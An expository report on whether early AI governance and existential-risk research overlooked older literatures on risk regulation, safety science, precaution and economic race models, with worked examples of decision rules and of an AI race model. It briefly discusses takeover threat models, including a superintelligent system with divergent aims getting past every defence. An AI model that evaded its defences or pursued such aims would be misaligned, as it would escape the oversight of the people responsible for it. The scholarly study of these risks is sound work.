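# Older literatures that early AI governance research overlooked or reinvented

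## What was early AI governance research, and which older fields is it said to have missed?

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists, political scientists and computer scientists work on it today, but between about 2013 and 2021, much of the research under that name came from a small circle funded mostly by philanthropic grants. These researchers cared less about the AI of their day than about far more capable systems that might follow. Their central worry was existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

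Critics have since said that this circle, or its near neighbours, spent years working out things already known in older disciplines, without crediting those disciplines. The five they name most often are risk regulation, regulatory studies, safety science, the political economy of technology, and development studies. Whether the criticism is fair depends a good deal on who wrote what and whom they cited.

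### Oxford, Cambridge and the Bay Area

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005; the university closed it in 2024. Two of its publications shaped the research that followed. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated a model of rival teams that skimp on safety to build advanced AI first. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than humans and how hard they might be to control. A case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research, lists the book among the work behind the institute's later influence on policy.

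In Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Its staff studied pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI. The San Francisco Bay Area contributed mainly engineers and money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley worked on how to keep a superintelligent machine under control, and OpenAI opened in 2015. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which backed many of these efforts, had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to where it estimates they will do the most good.

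The governance group proper formed at FHI around Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale. In 2017 Dafoe told an effective altruism conference in Boston that the world urgently needed research on "AI grand strategy". Soon afterwards, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he counted "almost a dozen of us" in what had become the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe still described the field as "in its infancy" in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. The centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

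### Two founding documents

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out the field's questions in 53 pages and 118 footnotes. He wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who give priority to extreme stakes, and he admitted in the preface that he was covering topics beyond his expertise. He distinguished AI safety, which deals with the technical questions of how to build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts around it. A complaint about "AI safety" may therefore not apply to governance researchers, or may apply only by association.

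Dafoe's motivating case is a hypothetical in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains such as cyber-operations or persuasion. He asks what laboratories, governments and publics should have worked out before then. Dafoe sees four ways it could end in catastrophe. Rulers could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make totalitarian control permanent. Great powers could go to war, by accident or by choice. Someone could build a superhuman system with aims that diverge from human values. Or, if the world escapes all of these, competition could gradually push every actor to give up what it cares about in order to keep up. He treats the four as negative externalities, the economist's term for harms that fall on people other than those who cause them.

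Dafoe divides the research into three clusters and explains them by analogy with building a new city. Work on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. It covers which capabilities might arrive, how fast, and what it would take to make them safe. Work on AI politics, which includes inequality, economic rivalry and arms races, is like studying the developers, residents and businesses who will fight over the site. Work on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan, and he calls it the least developed cluster. He also sketches increasingly strong institutions for stopping a race, from an agency that only sets safety standards, through one that also inspects and authorises sanctions, to a global body with a monopoly on the technology, which is roughly what American officials proposed for atomic energy in 1946.

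His footnotes cite mainly machine-learning preprints, reports from FHI and its Berkeley counterparts, and blog posts by people in the same circle, along with many economists writing on automation and scholars of international security. He anticipates his later critics when he discusses the design of political institutions. Political science and political economy already have the expertise, he says, so researchers should learn from those fields and recruit from them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution*, he wrote that the work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". The risk of reinvention was therefore known in 2018, but whether researchers heeded the warning has to be judged by what they then read.

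In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper whose first version dates from 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked a narrower question: if superintelligence is coming this century, how should people change their policy priorities, whatever those are now? If X is the weight a person currently gives to some goal, such as economic equality, and Y is the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, then f<sub>Y</sub>(X) is the weight that person should give the goal under Y. They look for goals on which people with very different values of X would all move in the same direction, like arrows in a vector field, so that they need not settle whose ideology is right.

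Basic income is an example. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion, or two to four times the world's output in 2017, depending on how output is measured. If the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, the same payment would take 5 per cent of output. Someone who cares only a little about the poor would reject the payment at 2017 output but could easily accept it after that growth. The paper derives a list of such "desiderata" under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population (which includes the treatment of digital minds) and process. Under process it lists speed, technical understanding and "first-principles thinking", since the usual assumptions may fail in such an unfamiliar setting, though it notes that very broad experience could serve instead.

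Their bibliography has about 75 entries, eleven of them by Bostrom alone. The rest are mostly philosophy, AI safety, economics, human-rights treaties and the physics of space settlement. The bibliography contains no safety science or development studies.

By 2023 researchers described the field differently. In his literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who had worked in the field since its early years, called it young and interdisciplinary and defined it as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI. He sorted the work into three kinds: clarifying the problem, identifying who could act and with what levers, and proposing policies. He also counted research on other technologies as relevant if AI researchers could learn from it, whether or not its authors had thought about AI. The review includes nuclear accidents, arms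 control and the theory of international institutions, mostly under the heading of "other lenses" on the problem. Maas guessed that he had captured at best 70 per cent of the work, partly because a significant share of it was unpublished. This makes it harder to test the charge that the field overlooked older literatures, because outsiders cannot check the references in unpublished work and scholars from older fields cannot correct it.

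### The five older literatures

Risk regulation is scholarship on how law and government should treat uncertain harms. One of its starting points is the engineer Chauncey Starr's 1969 article "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", which estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Psychologists later disputed the figure, but not the finding that people judge a hazard by more than its expected death toll. People also care whether they chose the hazard, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. The literature also includes the precautionary principle, the view that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. No footnote in the 2018 agenda names a work on the principle.

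Regulatory studies examines how officials design and enforce rules, and how firms evade the rules or win over the officials. "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the classic account of how firms win officials over. Few scholars accept his claim in its strongest form, that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. The part that has lasted is that a few firms with a lot at stake will usually out-organise a large public whose members each have little at stake, and that regulators tend to come to favour the firms unless something prevents it. The one section of the agenda with "regulation" in its title has a single footnote, which cites an article on Sputnik in a CIA journal. Elsewhere Dafoe points to a reading list on industry self-regulation, and Bostrom and colleagues cite a law article by Matthew Scherer on regulating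 AI.

Safety science studies accidents and how to prevent them in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow argued that where parts interact in complex ways and there is no slack between one step and the next, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster that no operator could foresee. Scholars still disagree about whether good organisation can prevent such disasters, but hardly any dispute that major accidents seldom come from one broken part or one careless worker. The claim that early AI governance research missed this field is questionable, because Dafoe cites Perrow, Scott Sagan's 1993 study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and a 2018 paper by Maas on "normal AI accidents". But Dafoe gives the theory only one sentence and one example, the 2010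 stock-market "flash crash".

The political economy of technology studies how money, power and institutions determine which technologies get built and who gains. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble examined the automation of American machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers could record a skilled machinist's movements and play them back, or they could program the tool from an office. Managers and the Air Force backed office programming, which moved control off the shop floor, and Noble argued that cost alone does not explain their choice. Historians of technology now widely accept his broader point that several designs are usually workable and that those who pay choose among them. This contradicts technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path whatever societies choose. Dafoe's agenda does address who gains, citing economists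 on dominant firms and on labour's falling share of income, but it cites no historian on how such choices get made.

Development studies covers how poorer countries change economically and politically, and how the power of richer countries affects that change. Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations, argued in a 1950 report that industrial countries kept the gains from their own technical progress and that little of them reached exporters of raw materials. Economists have disputed his price data ever since, but they largely agree that the benefits of a new technology do not reach poorer countries automatically. Dafoe cites one paper that applies "high development theory" to flows of data, and gives a few lines to countries that fear exclusion from the AI industry.

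### Who makes the charge, and against whom

The best-known accusations are aimed at work adjacent to early AI governance research, and none of the critics set out to check the early governance researchers' references. In *Democratising Risk*, in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp attacked existential-risk studies for a dominant approach they thought too narrow in its values and methods. In 2022 Roel Dobbe, writing on AI in general and technical work in particular, urged researchers to take up system safety, the branch of safety science that traces accidents to interactions among people, machines and organisations as well as to failed parts. A year later Simeon Campos criticised the AI company Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add safeguards as models cross capability thresholds, as "risk management done wrong". Marie-Therese Png came closest to the governance field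 in 2022, when she contrasted the dominant discussion of AI governance with the concerns of the Global South, but the discussion she meant was much wider than the dozen or so people at Oxford.

Existential-risk studies and AI governance share some of the same people, so accusations of neglecting older fields spread from one to the other. Bostrom, for example, wrote founding texts for both. Even for existential-risk studies, the record is mixed. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field's history up to 2020 into three waves. Transhumanism, the hope of enhancing human beings through technology, drove the first, and effective altruism, with its concern for the very long-term future, drove the second. The third grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, so on this account older disciplines did influence the field, but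 only late.

Some early AI governance researchers did know these older fields. Miles Brundage worked at FHI while writing a doctoral dissertation that applied responsible innovation, a school of thought from science policy, to AI. His committee at Arizona State University included David Guston, a leading figure in that school. Even in a small group, though, his knowledge would not necessarily have shown up in his colleagues' writing.

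### A test for each case

Scattered examples can make almost any young field look ignorant or well read, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each case.

1. Did an earlier work say the same thing? A shared topic is too little; the older author must have made the claim, or one so close that the newer claim adds nothing to it.
2. Was it within reach? A standard textbook was. A consultancy report in a single archive was not.
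3. Did the AI paper cite it? Only the paper's own reference list can settle this.
4. Would citing it have changed the conclusion? If not, the omission is a lapse of courtesy, and the policy advice stands.

This report distinguishes four things that critics tend to confuse. Overlooking means leaving out a relevant older result. Reinvention is worse, because it means presenting as new an idea that an older literature had already worked out, without citing it. Relabelling puts a new name on an established practice, as when AI companies say "evaluations" for a part of what engineers call risk assessment. Independent derivation means reaching an old result by a different route without knowing of it. It can look just like reinvention, since the citation is missing in both cases, but its argument has new premises and steps, which give some extra reason to believe the result.

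In their paper on superintelligent AI, Bostrom and colleagues point out that a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still share the risk from superintelligence, and they conclude that she is owed a share of the benefits. Without citing a source for the idea, they then generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle" for public policy, under which people endangered by an activity would receive compensation for the risk itself, before any harm occurs.

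A very similar idea already existed. In 1977 Michael O'Hare proposed paying communities that agree to live beside hazardous facilities, and in 1980 Massachusetts wrote negotiated compensation into its law on siting hazardous waste plants. O'Hare's article appeared in an ordinary policy journal and would have been easy to find. It would not have changed the fairness argument, which does not depend on anyone's consent, but the practical advice would have needed more care. When Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed Swiss villagers about a proposed nuclear waste store, just over half were willing to accept it, but support fell to about a quarter when the question included money. It seems many people were willing to accept the store as a civic duty but not in return for payment. By the four questions this is a modest reinvention, and the missing literature contained evidence that a government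 adopting the principle would have wanted.

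## Did existential-risk researchers ignore scholarship on catastrophe and precaution?

Existential-risk researchers cited more scholarship on catastrophe and precaution than their critics suggest, but they seldom used it except to support points they already held. Nick Bostrom's two founding papers on existential risk are the best place to check this, because much later work in existential-risk studies, and some in AI governance, starts from them.

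### What risk scholars had worked out

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge who helped to found the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He applied cost-benefit analysis, which regulators use to assess rules in money terms, to disasters that could end civilisation, including asteroid strikes, particle-accelerator accidents and superintelligent robots. Posner valued human extinction at a deliberately low $600 trillion. That figure would justify spending up to $600 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, without counting the trillions of people who might live in the distant future. He also divided what a government spends against a disaster by the disaster's cost to find the probability that the spending implies.

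The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle, which would have regulators ban a risky activity until its backers prove it safe. Bans carry risks too, since people can die waiting for a drug that a regulator keeps off the market. A regulator who applied the strong principle consistently would therefore have to forbid every option, including inaction. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein kept a narrower version for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities, one option could end far worse than the rest, and avoiding that option means giving up fairly little, he thought it reasonable to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. For irreversible harm, he borrowed the idea of an option from finance, arguing that it can be worth giving something up now to keep a choice open until people know more.

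The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 why ordinary cost-benefit analysis can break down for catastrophes. If disasters ten times as damaging are a hundred times less likely, each tenfold step up in damage adds less to the expected loss than the last, and an analyst can safely ignore the extremes. If they are only five times less likely, each step adds twice as much as the last, and the total depends almost entirely on the worst disasters, about which there is the least data. Statisticians call this second kind of distribution fat-tailed. Applying this to climate change, Weitzman found that under some assumptions about risk and welfare there is no upper limit to what society should pay to avoid the worst outcomes, so any finite answer comes from a cap the analyst chose. William Nordhaus, the leading economist of climate change, replied that the result holds only under special conditions.

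In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener asked what new dangers a remedy creates. Lighter cars, for instance, burn less fuel but protect their occupants less well in a crash. Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to weigh the risk they are targeting against these "countervailing" risks, even when those fall on different people.

Wiener's "The Tragedy of the Uncommons" (2016) explains why societies neglect very rare catastrophes. People can't recall a recent example, they become numb to enormous death tolls, and the threat of a lawsuit can't deter someone whose mistake would also destroy the courts. He argued that the best reason to act early against such risks is that nobody gets to learn from experience. Bostrom had already made the same argument in existential-risk research in 2002.

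### What Bostrom cited

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) claimed that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks, partly because trial and error is useless when the first error is fatal. He also complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk. Yet his 104 references include two works on the precautionary principle and three articles from *Risk Analysis*, the field's main journal. In a note, he accepted what he called the principle's core wisdom, that people must act on their best estimate of a danger even if the danger later proves to have been impossible. He considered stronger versions that shift the burden of proof too simple. Sunstein later made much the same argument at greater length.

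*Risk versus Risk* was seven years old by then, and Bostrom did not cite it. The book would have helped him assess his most alarming proposal. He imagines a country rejecting international rules that would monitor advanced nanotechnology and temporarily limit its uses. The rules are meant to stop anyone from building self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere. He concludes that other states must be ready to attack that country pre-emptively if persuasion and pressure fail. He says the attackers should use no more force than necessary and might compensate the country's people. He does not weigh the chance that the attack would set off a larger war, which is the kind of countervailing risk that Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to count.

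Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, cited Posner and Weitzman for the claim that even a small probability of existential catastrophe can matter a great deal. He also listed Posner, with Sunstein, among authors who take a broad view of global catastrophes. He still did not cite Graham and Wiener, but this time he made their point himself. He warned that fear of speculative dangers could become an excuse for aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or cuts to civil liberties, and that the outcome "could easily be a net increase in existential risk". By the four questions of the previous section, Graham and Wiener's work was an older source that he left out although it was easy to find. Citing it would have changed little in 2013, though it might have changed the passage on pre-emptive attack in 2002.

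Existential-risk researchers also published in the specialists' own journals. Bostrom draws on his article with Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg in *Risk Analysis*, and on a 2010 article in the *Journal of Risk Research* by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg. Ord later brought the subject to general readers with *The Precipice* (2020). The 2010 article shows that when an analysis finds a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis is flawed can account for most of the risk. Suppose physicists put the risk from an experiment at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure.

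Existential-risk researchers knew the older scholarship but did not entirely trust it. Bostrom worried that too much of any new funding would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, and too little to machine superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology. Dafoe's lack of sources on the precautionary principle suggests that AI governance research neglected the older scholarship more than existential-risk research did.

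### Maxipok, and what its arithmetic depends on

Bostrom's main practical proposal, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb, and only for acts motivated by impersonal concern for humanity. He justifies it by expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

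If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, Bostrom estimates, extinction would prevent at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. If minds can run on computers throughout the reachable universe, his estimate rises to 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10<sup>20</sup> lives. His own inputs give 10<sup>30</sup>, ten billion times more. The slip doesn't affect his argument, which is itself a reason for unease, because with stakes this large hardly any cost or correction could change the answer. Weitzman's critics had made a similar complaint about unlimited losses. Bostrom acknowledges in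 an endnote that very small chances raise unresolved problems, and he had published a short paper on one of them, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2009.

Maxipok sounds like maximin, but Bostrom rejects maximin. He argues that nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, because a cosmic accident could in principle kill everyone tomorrow. The worst outcome of every act is therefore extinction, and maximin would recommend whichever act is most enjoyable if the end is near. This defeats maximin as a general rule. It is a much weaker objection to Sunstein's version, which applies only where one option's worst case is clearly worse than the others', and Bostrom does not discuss that version. The only work he cites on maximin is John Rawls's, which uses the word in a different sense.

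The rules would lead to different choices if, for example, the world's governments had to decide together about a new biotechnology, with 8 billion people alive. Releasing it now would save 30 million lives but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. Requiring five years of testing first would save 20 million lives and lower that chance to 1 in 20,000. Banning it would save nobody and remove the danger.

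If we count only people now alive, release causes 8 million expected deaths and saves 30 million lives, a net gain of 22 million. Testing gains 19.6 million and a ban gains nothing, so expected value favours release. But if we include Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, release loses 10 trillion expected lives and testing loses 500 billion, so the same method favours a ban. Maximin also favours a ban, because a ban is the only option that cannot end in extinction. The strong precautionary principle favours a ban too.

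A limited precautionary rule in Sunstein's spirit might let governments accept up to two fewer lives saved for each expected death from catastrophe they avoid. Under that rule, they could choose testing over release, which would save 10 million fewer lives but avoid 7.6 million expected deaths. The rule would not let them go from testing to a ban, because a further 20 million lives would go unsaved to avoid 0.4 million more expected deaths.

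Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a natural pandemic will kill everyone, and that the new technology, tested or not, would halve that chance. The total chance of extinction is then about 1.5 in 1,000 if the technology is released untested, 0.55 in 1,000 if it is tested first, and 1 in 1,000 if it is banned.

| Rule | New technology is the only danger | Pandemic danger as well |
|---|---|---|
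| Expected value, people now alive | Release | Release |
| Expected value with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, or maxipok | Ban | Test |
| Maximin | Ban | No useful answer |
| Strong precaution | Ban | Ban |
| Limited precaution, two for one | Test | Test |

Strong precaution now leads governments to accept nearly twice the extinction risk they would face with testing, because it considers only the danger from the new technology. Graham and Wiener warned of this kind of outcome. Maximin stops being useful for the reason Bostrom gave. Expected value can favour either release or a ban, depending on whose lives the analyst counts. Much of the disagreement over maxipok is therefore about the value of future people, and would remain even if everyone agreed on a decision rule.

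### Risk is more than hazard

In *Democratising Risk* (2024), a revised version of their 2021 paper, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential-risk studies. This approach combines transhumanism, the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, and an overriding concern for the far future. They blame it for a crude way of assessing risk, in which researchers list dangers and ask whether each could kill everyone. Both worked in the field when they wrote the original paper, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Cambridge centre for existential risk.

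Specialists in climate change and disasters dropped that method some time ago. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, divides risk into several components. The hazard is the damaging event, exposure is who and what it could reach, and vulnerability is how easily they are harmed. Response is what people do about the danger, which can add risks of its own.

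Cremer and Kemp illustrate this with volcanoes. Ord concentrates on super-eruptions, which could darken the sky worldwide. They point out that a smaller eruption could also do catastrophic damage if it knocked out infrastructure that much of the world depends on. In 2021 the volcanologist Lara Mani and two colleagues made that case in *Nature Communications*. The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about a hundred times larger but, by their estimate, cost less than a fifth as much.

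Cremer and Kemp give another example, about responding to a threat. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This might look safe enough on its own, but if a war or solar storm stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would return very quickly.

The same approach applies to AI. If a widely used model started giving dangerous instructions, the model would be the hazard. Exposure would depend on how many hospitals and power companies use it, and vulnerability on whether their staff could still work without it. An emergency shutdown that left them without a backup would be a response risk. Governments could reduce exposure and vulnerability even without knowing how capable the next model would be.

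A defender of the older approach can reply that some hazards are too large for the four-part framework to matter. If a superintelligent system could get past every defence, everyone would be exposed and vulnerable from the start, and the only useful question would be whether anyone builds it and with what aims. The framework's value for extreme AI risk therefore depends on whether defences could stop such a system, or at least delay it. Cremer and Kemp do not settle that question, but they object that accounts of extinction by AI are far from complete. They also object to giving such accounts precise probabilities, because the numbers can make a researcher's personal judgement look objective.

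### Who had already taken it up

Some existential-risk researchers had adopted the framework before the criticism appeared. In "Governing Boring Apocalypses" (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas proposed studying global catastrophes through hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. Maas later reviewed the literature on advanced AI governance, so at least one person in that field knew this work well. Also in 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues in Cambridge classified catastrophes by the critical system under threat, how the harm spreads across the world, and the failures that leave people unable to prevent it.

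Few others followed. In the original *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) counted 24 citations of Liu and his colleagues by May 2021, against 1,046 for Bostrom's two papers combined, though they acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect. By then, Bostrom's papers had been out for 19 and 8 years, and the newer article for about three. Counted per paper per year, Bostrom's lead falls from more than forty to one to about five to one. That is still a large lead, but it seems to owe more to the newer article's later publication than to researchers refusing to read it.

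Kemp and ten co-authors applied the approach to climate science in "Climate Endgame" (2022), which called for an "integrated catastrophe assessment" of how disasters set one another off. The same year, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika used the disaster researchers' formula in technical AI safety, treating risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

The best evidence on the whole field is a 2025 bibliometric review by Florian Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp. They collected 3,437 documents from the Scopus database that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and sorted them by shared references into ten clusters, some about particular dangers such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They recommended closer links with neighbouring fields, including research on systemic risk. Their method shows which documents cite the same sources, but not whether researchers overlooked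 older results.

Effective altruists who answered the 2021 paper conceded some of its points, including that "existential risk" is an ambiguous term and that a split between direct and indirect risks is crude. Their main objection was that much more modest values lead to the same priorities. Someone might hope that Earth will support 8 billion ordinary humans for another 100,000 years, and give a future life 1 per cent of the weight of a present one. That future contains about 10 trillion lives, which count as 100 billion. In the biotechnology example, this person would choose testing whether or not the example includes the pandemic danger. Rejecting an immediate release therefore does not require Bostrom's astronomical numbers, though the outright ban that maxipok recommends in the simpler case does. Other readers thought that Cremer and Kemp had attacked uncharitable versions of their opponents'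 views, and Bostrom had indeed warned that remedies can be dangerous.

### The argument returns in 2025

The old dispute about precaution returned in AI policy as a dispute about evidence. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani, wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the precautionary principle for AI because there are no past data for checking estimates of a catastrophe.

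Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and harms that are hard to measure get less study. A long run without disaster may also prove little, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. They compared some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco companies, and noted that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The criticism of disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the seventeen were wrong.

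The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' case is their distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because registering models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks all produce the missing evidence. This is close to Sunstein's argument for accepting a small burden now in order to choose better later, though they do not draw on him. The distinction also narrows their disagreement with the seventeen researchers, who object mainly to policies that would be hard to reverse.

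The remaining question is how serious the drawbacks of process rules are. Casper and colleagues consider the burden on developers and the fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. They conclude that registration would create some unnecessary paperwork, a negligible burden compared with the risks. Graham and Wiener would have looked for other drawbacks, such as whether a government register of the most capable models would help foreign spies decide which companies to steal from.

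## Had economists already modelled the AI race?

Economists had been modelling races to invent things for more than thirty years before researchers at Oxford modelled one for AI. The worst outcome in the economists' models was that firms wasted money, whereas in the Oxford model the winner could cause a disaster for everybody. Most of what was new in the Oxford model came from that change.

### A race with a disaster at the end

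Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more capability decides the race and the less a team can get ahead by skimping on safety.

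A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

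Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, because its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

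es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)), and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, which gives a 1/2 chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 1/5, which raises the chance to 4/5. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five still face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(ne − e + 1), capped at 1, which is complete safety. So the weakest teams are the least safe. When every team knows every capability, only the best team's lead over the second, Δ, matters. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by slightly more than Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety. Letting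 the leader win gives the second team (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e. At e = 1, a leader who is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk of disaster.

The formulas give these chances of disaster at e = 1:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
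|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams are safest in every row when they know no one's capability, not even their own, and Armstrong and colleagues report that this holds throughout their model. The order of the other two columns can change. When enmity is below 1 and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and, in some circumstances, having teams keep information about their own progress secret.

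### What economists already knew

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied identical firms that each pay for research up front. Spending more brings a firm's expected breakthrough forward, but the actual date is random, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that each firm spends less as more firms enter, although the invention still arrives sooner, and that free entry attracts more firms than is best for society. A year later, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one wins. This reversed the effect on spending, so each firm spends more as more firms enter.

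Also in 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that competition can push firms to do research faster than is good for society. Later in the decade, Drew Fudenberg and co-authors, and then Christopher Harris and John Vickers, modelled races in which firms can see one another's progress. In these models a firm that falls behind may give up, which lets the leader slow down.

Economists had also studied contests in general. In the simplest version of Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Together, n equal rivals spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, so two rivals spend half of it and five spend four-fifths. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the same fractions as the chances of disaster when μ = 1 and e = 1. The exact match depends on those settings, but the logic is similar, since contestants in both models give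 up part of the prize's value for a better chance of winning it, either by spending money or by accepting a lower chance that the AI works.

The tournament model that Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published in 1981 to explain pay is an even closer match. Workers choose how hard to work, luck raises or lowers their output, and the worker with the best output earns the higher of two salaries. Each worker weighs the burden of a little more effort against the extra chance of promotion, multiplied by the gap between the salaries. The calculation that gives s = μ/(ne) has the same form.

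Economists had also studied firms that gamble in research races. Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in 1987 that competing firms choose riskier projects than is best for society, because coming a close second earns nothing. In 2003 Luís Cabral found that the leading firm tends to choose the safe research path and the firm behind it the risky one. The risk in these models is that a firm's own project will fail, which costs the firm its investment but does not harm its rivals.

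The 2013 report cites none of this. Five of its seven references are about advanced AI in general, and the other two, on confining an AI and on information hazards, are by its own authors. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The economics was easy to find. Loury's article appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the discipline's leading journals, and now has 566 citations in the EconPapers database.

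The AI race models did, however, add the risk of a shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write in *Racing to Ruin* that a common disaster separates their model from the patent race models of the 1980s, one of which Fudenberg co-wrote. This risk also reverses the usual policy concern. Gilbert, an economist who surveyed the theory and evidence on competition and research, notes that research returns more to society than to the firm that pays for it, so a race that speeds up ordinary research may correct a shortfall in research. If speed also endangers bystanders, the race can do net harm. The general idea that rivals may hold back because they fear the same outcome was older, and Thomas Schelling had developed it for nuclear strategy by 1960.

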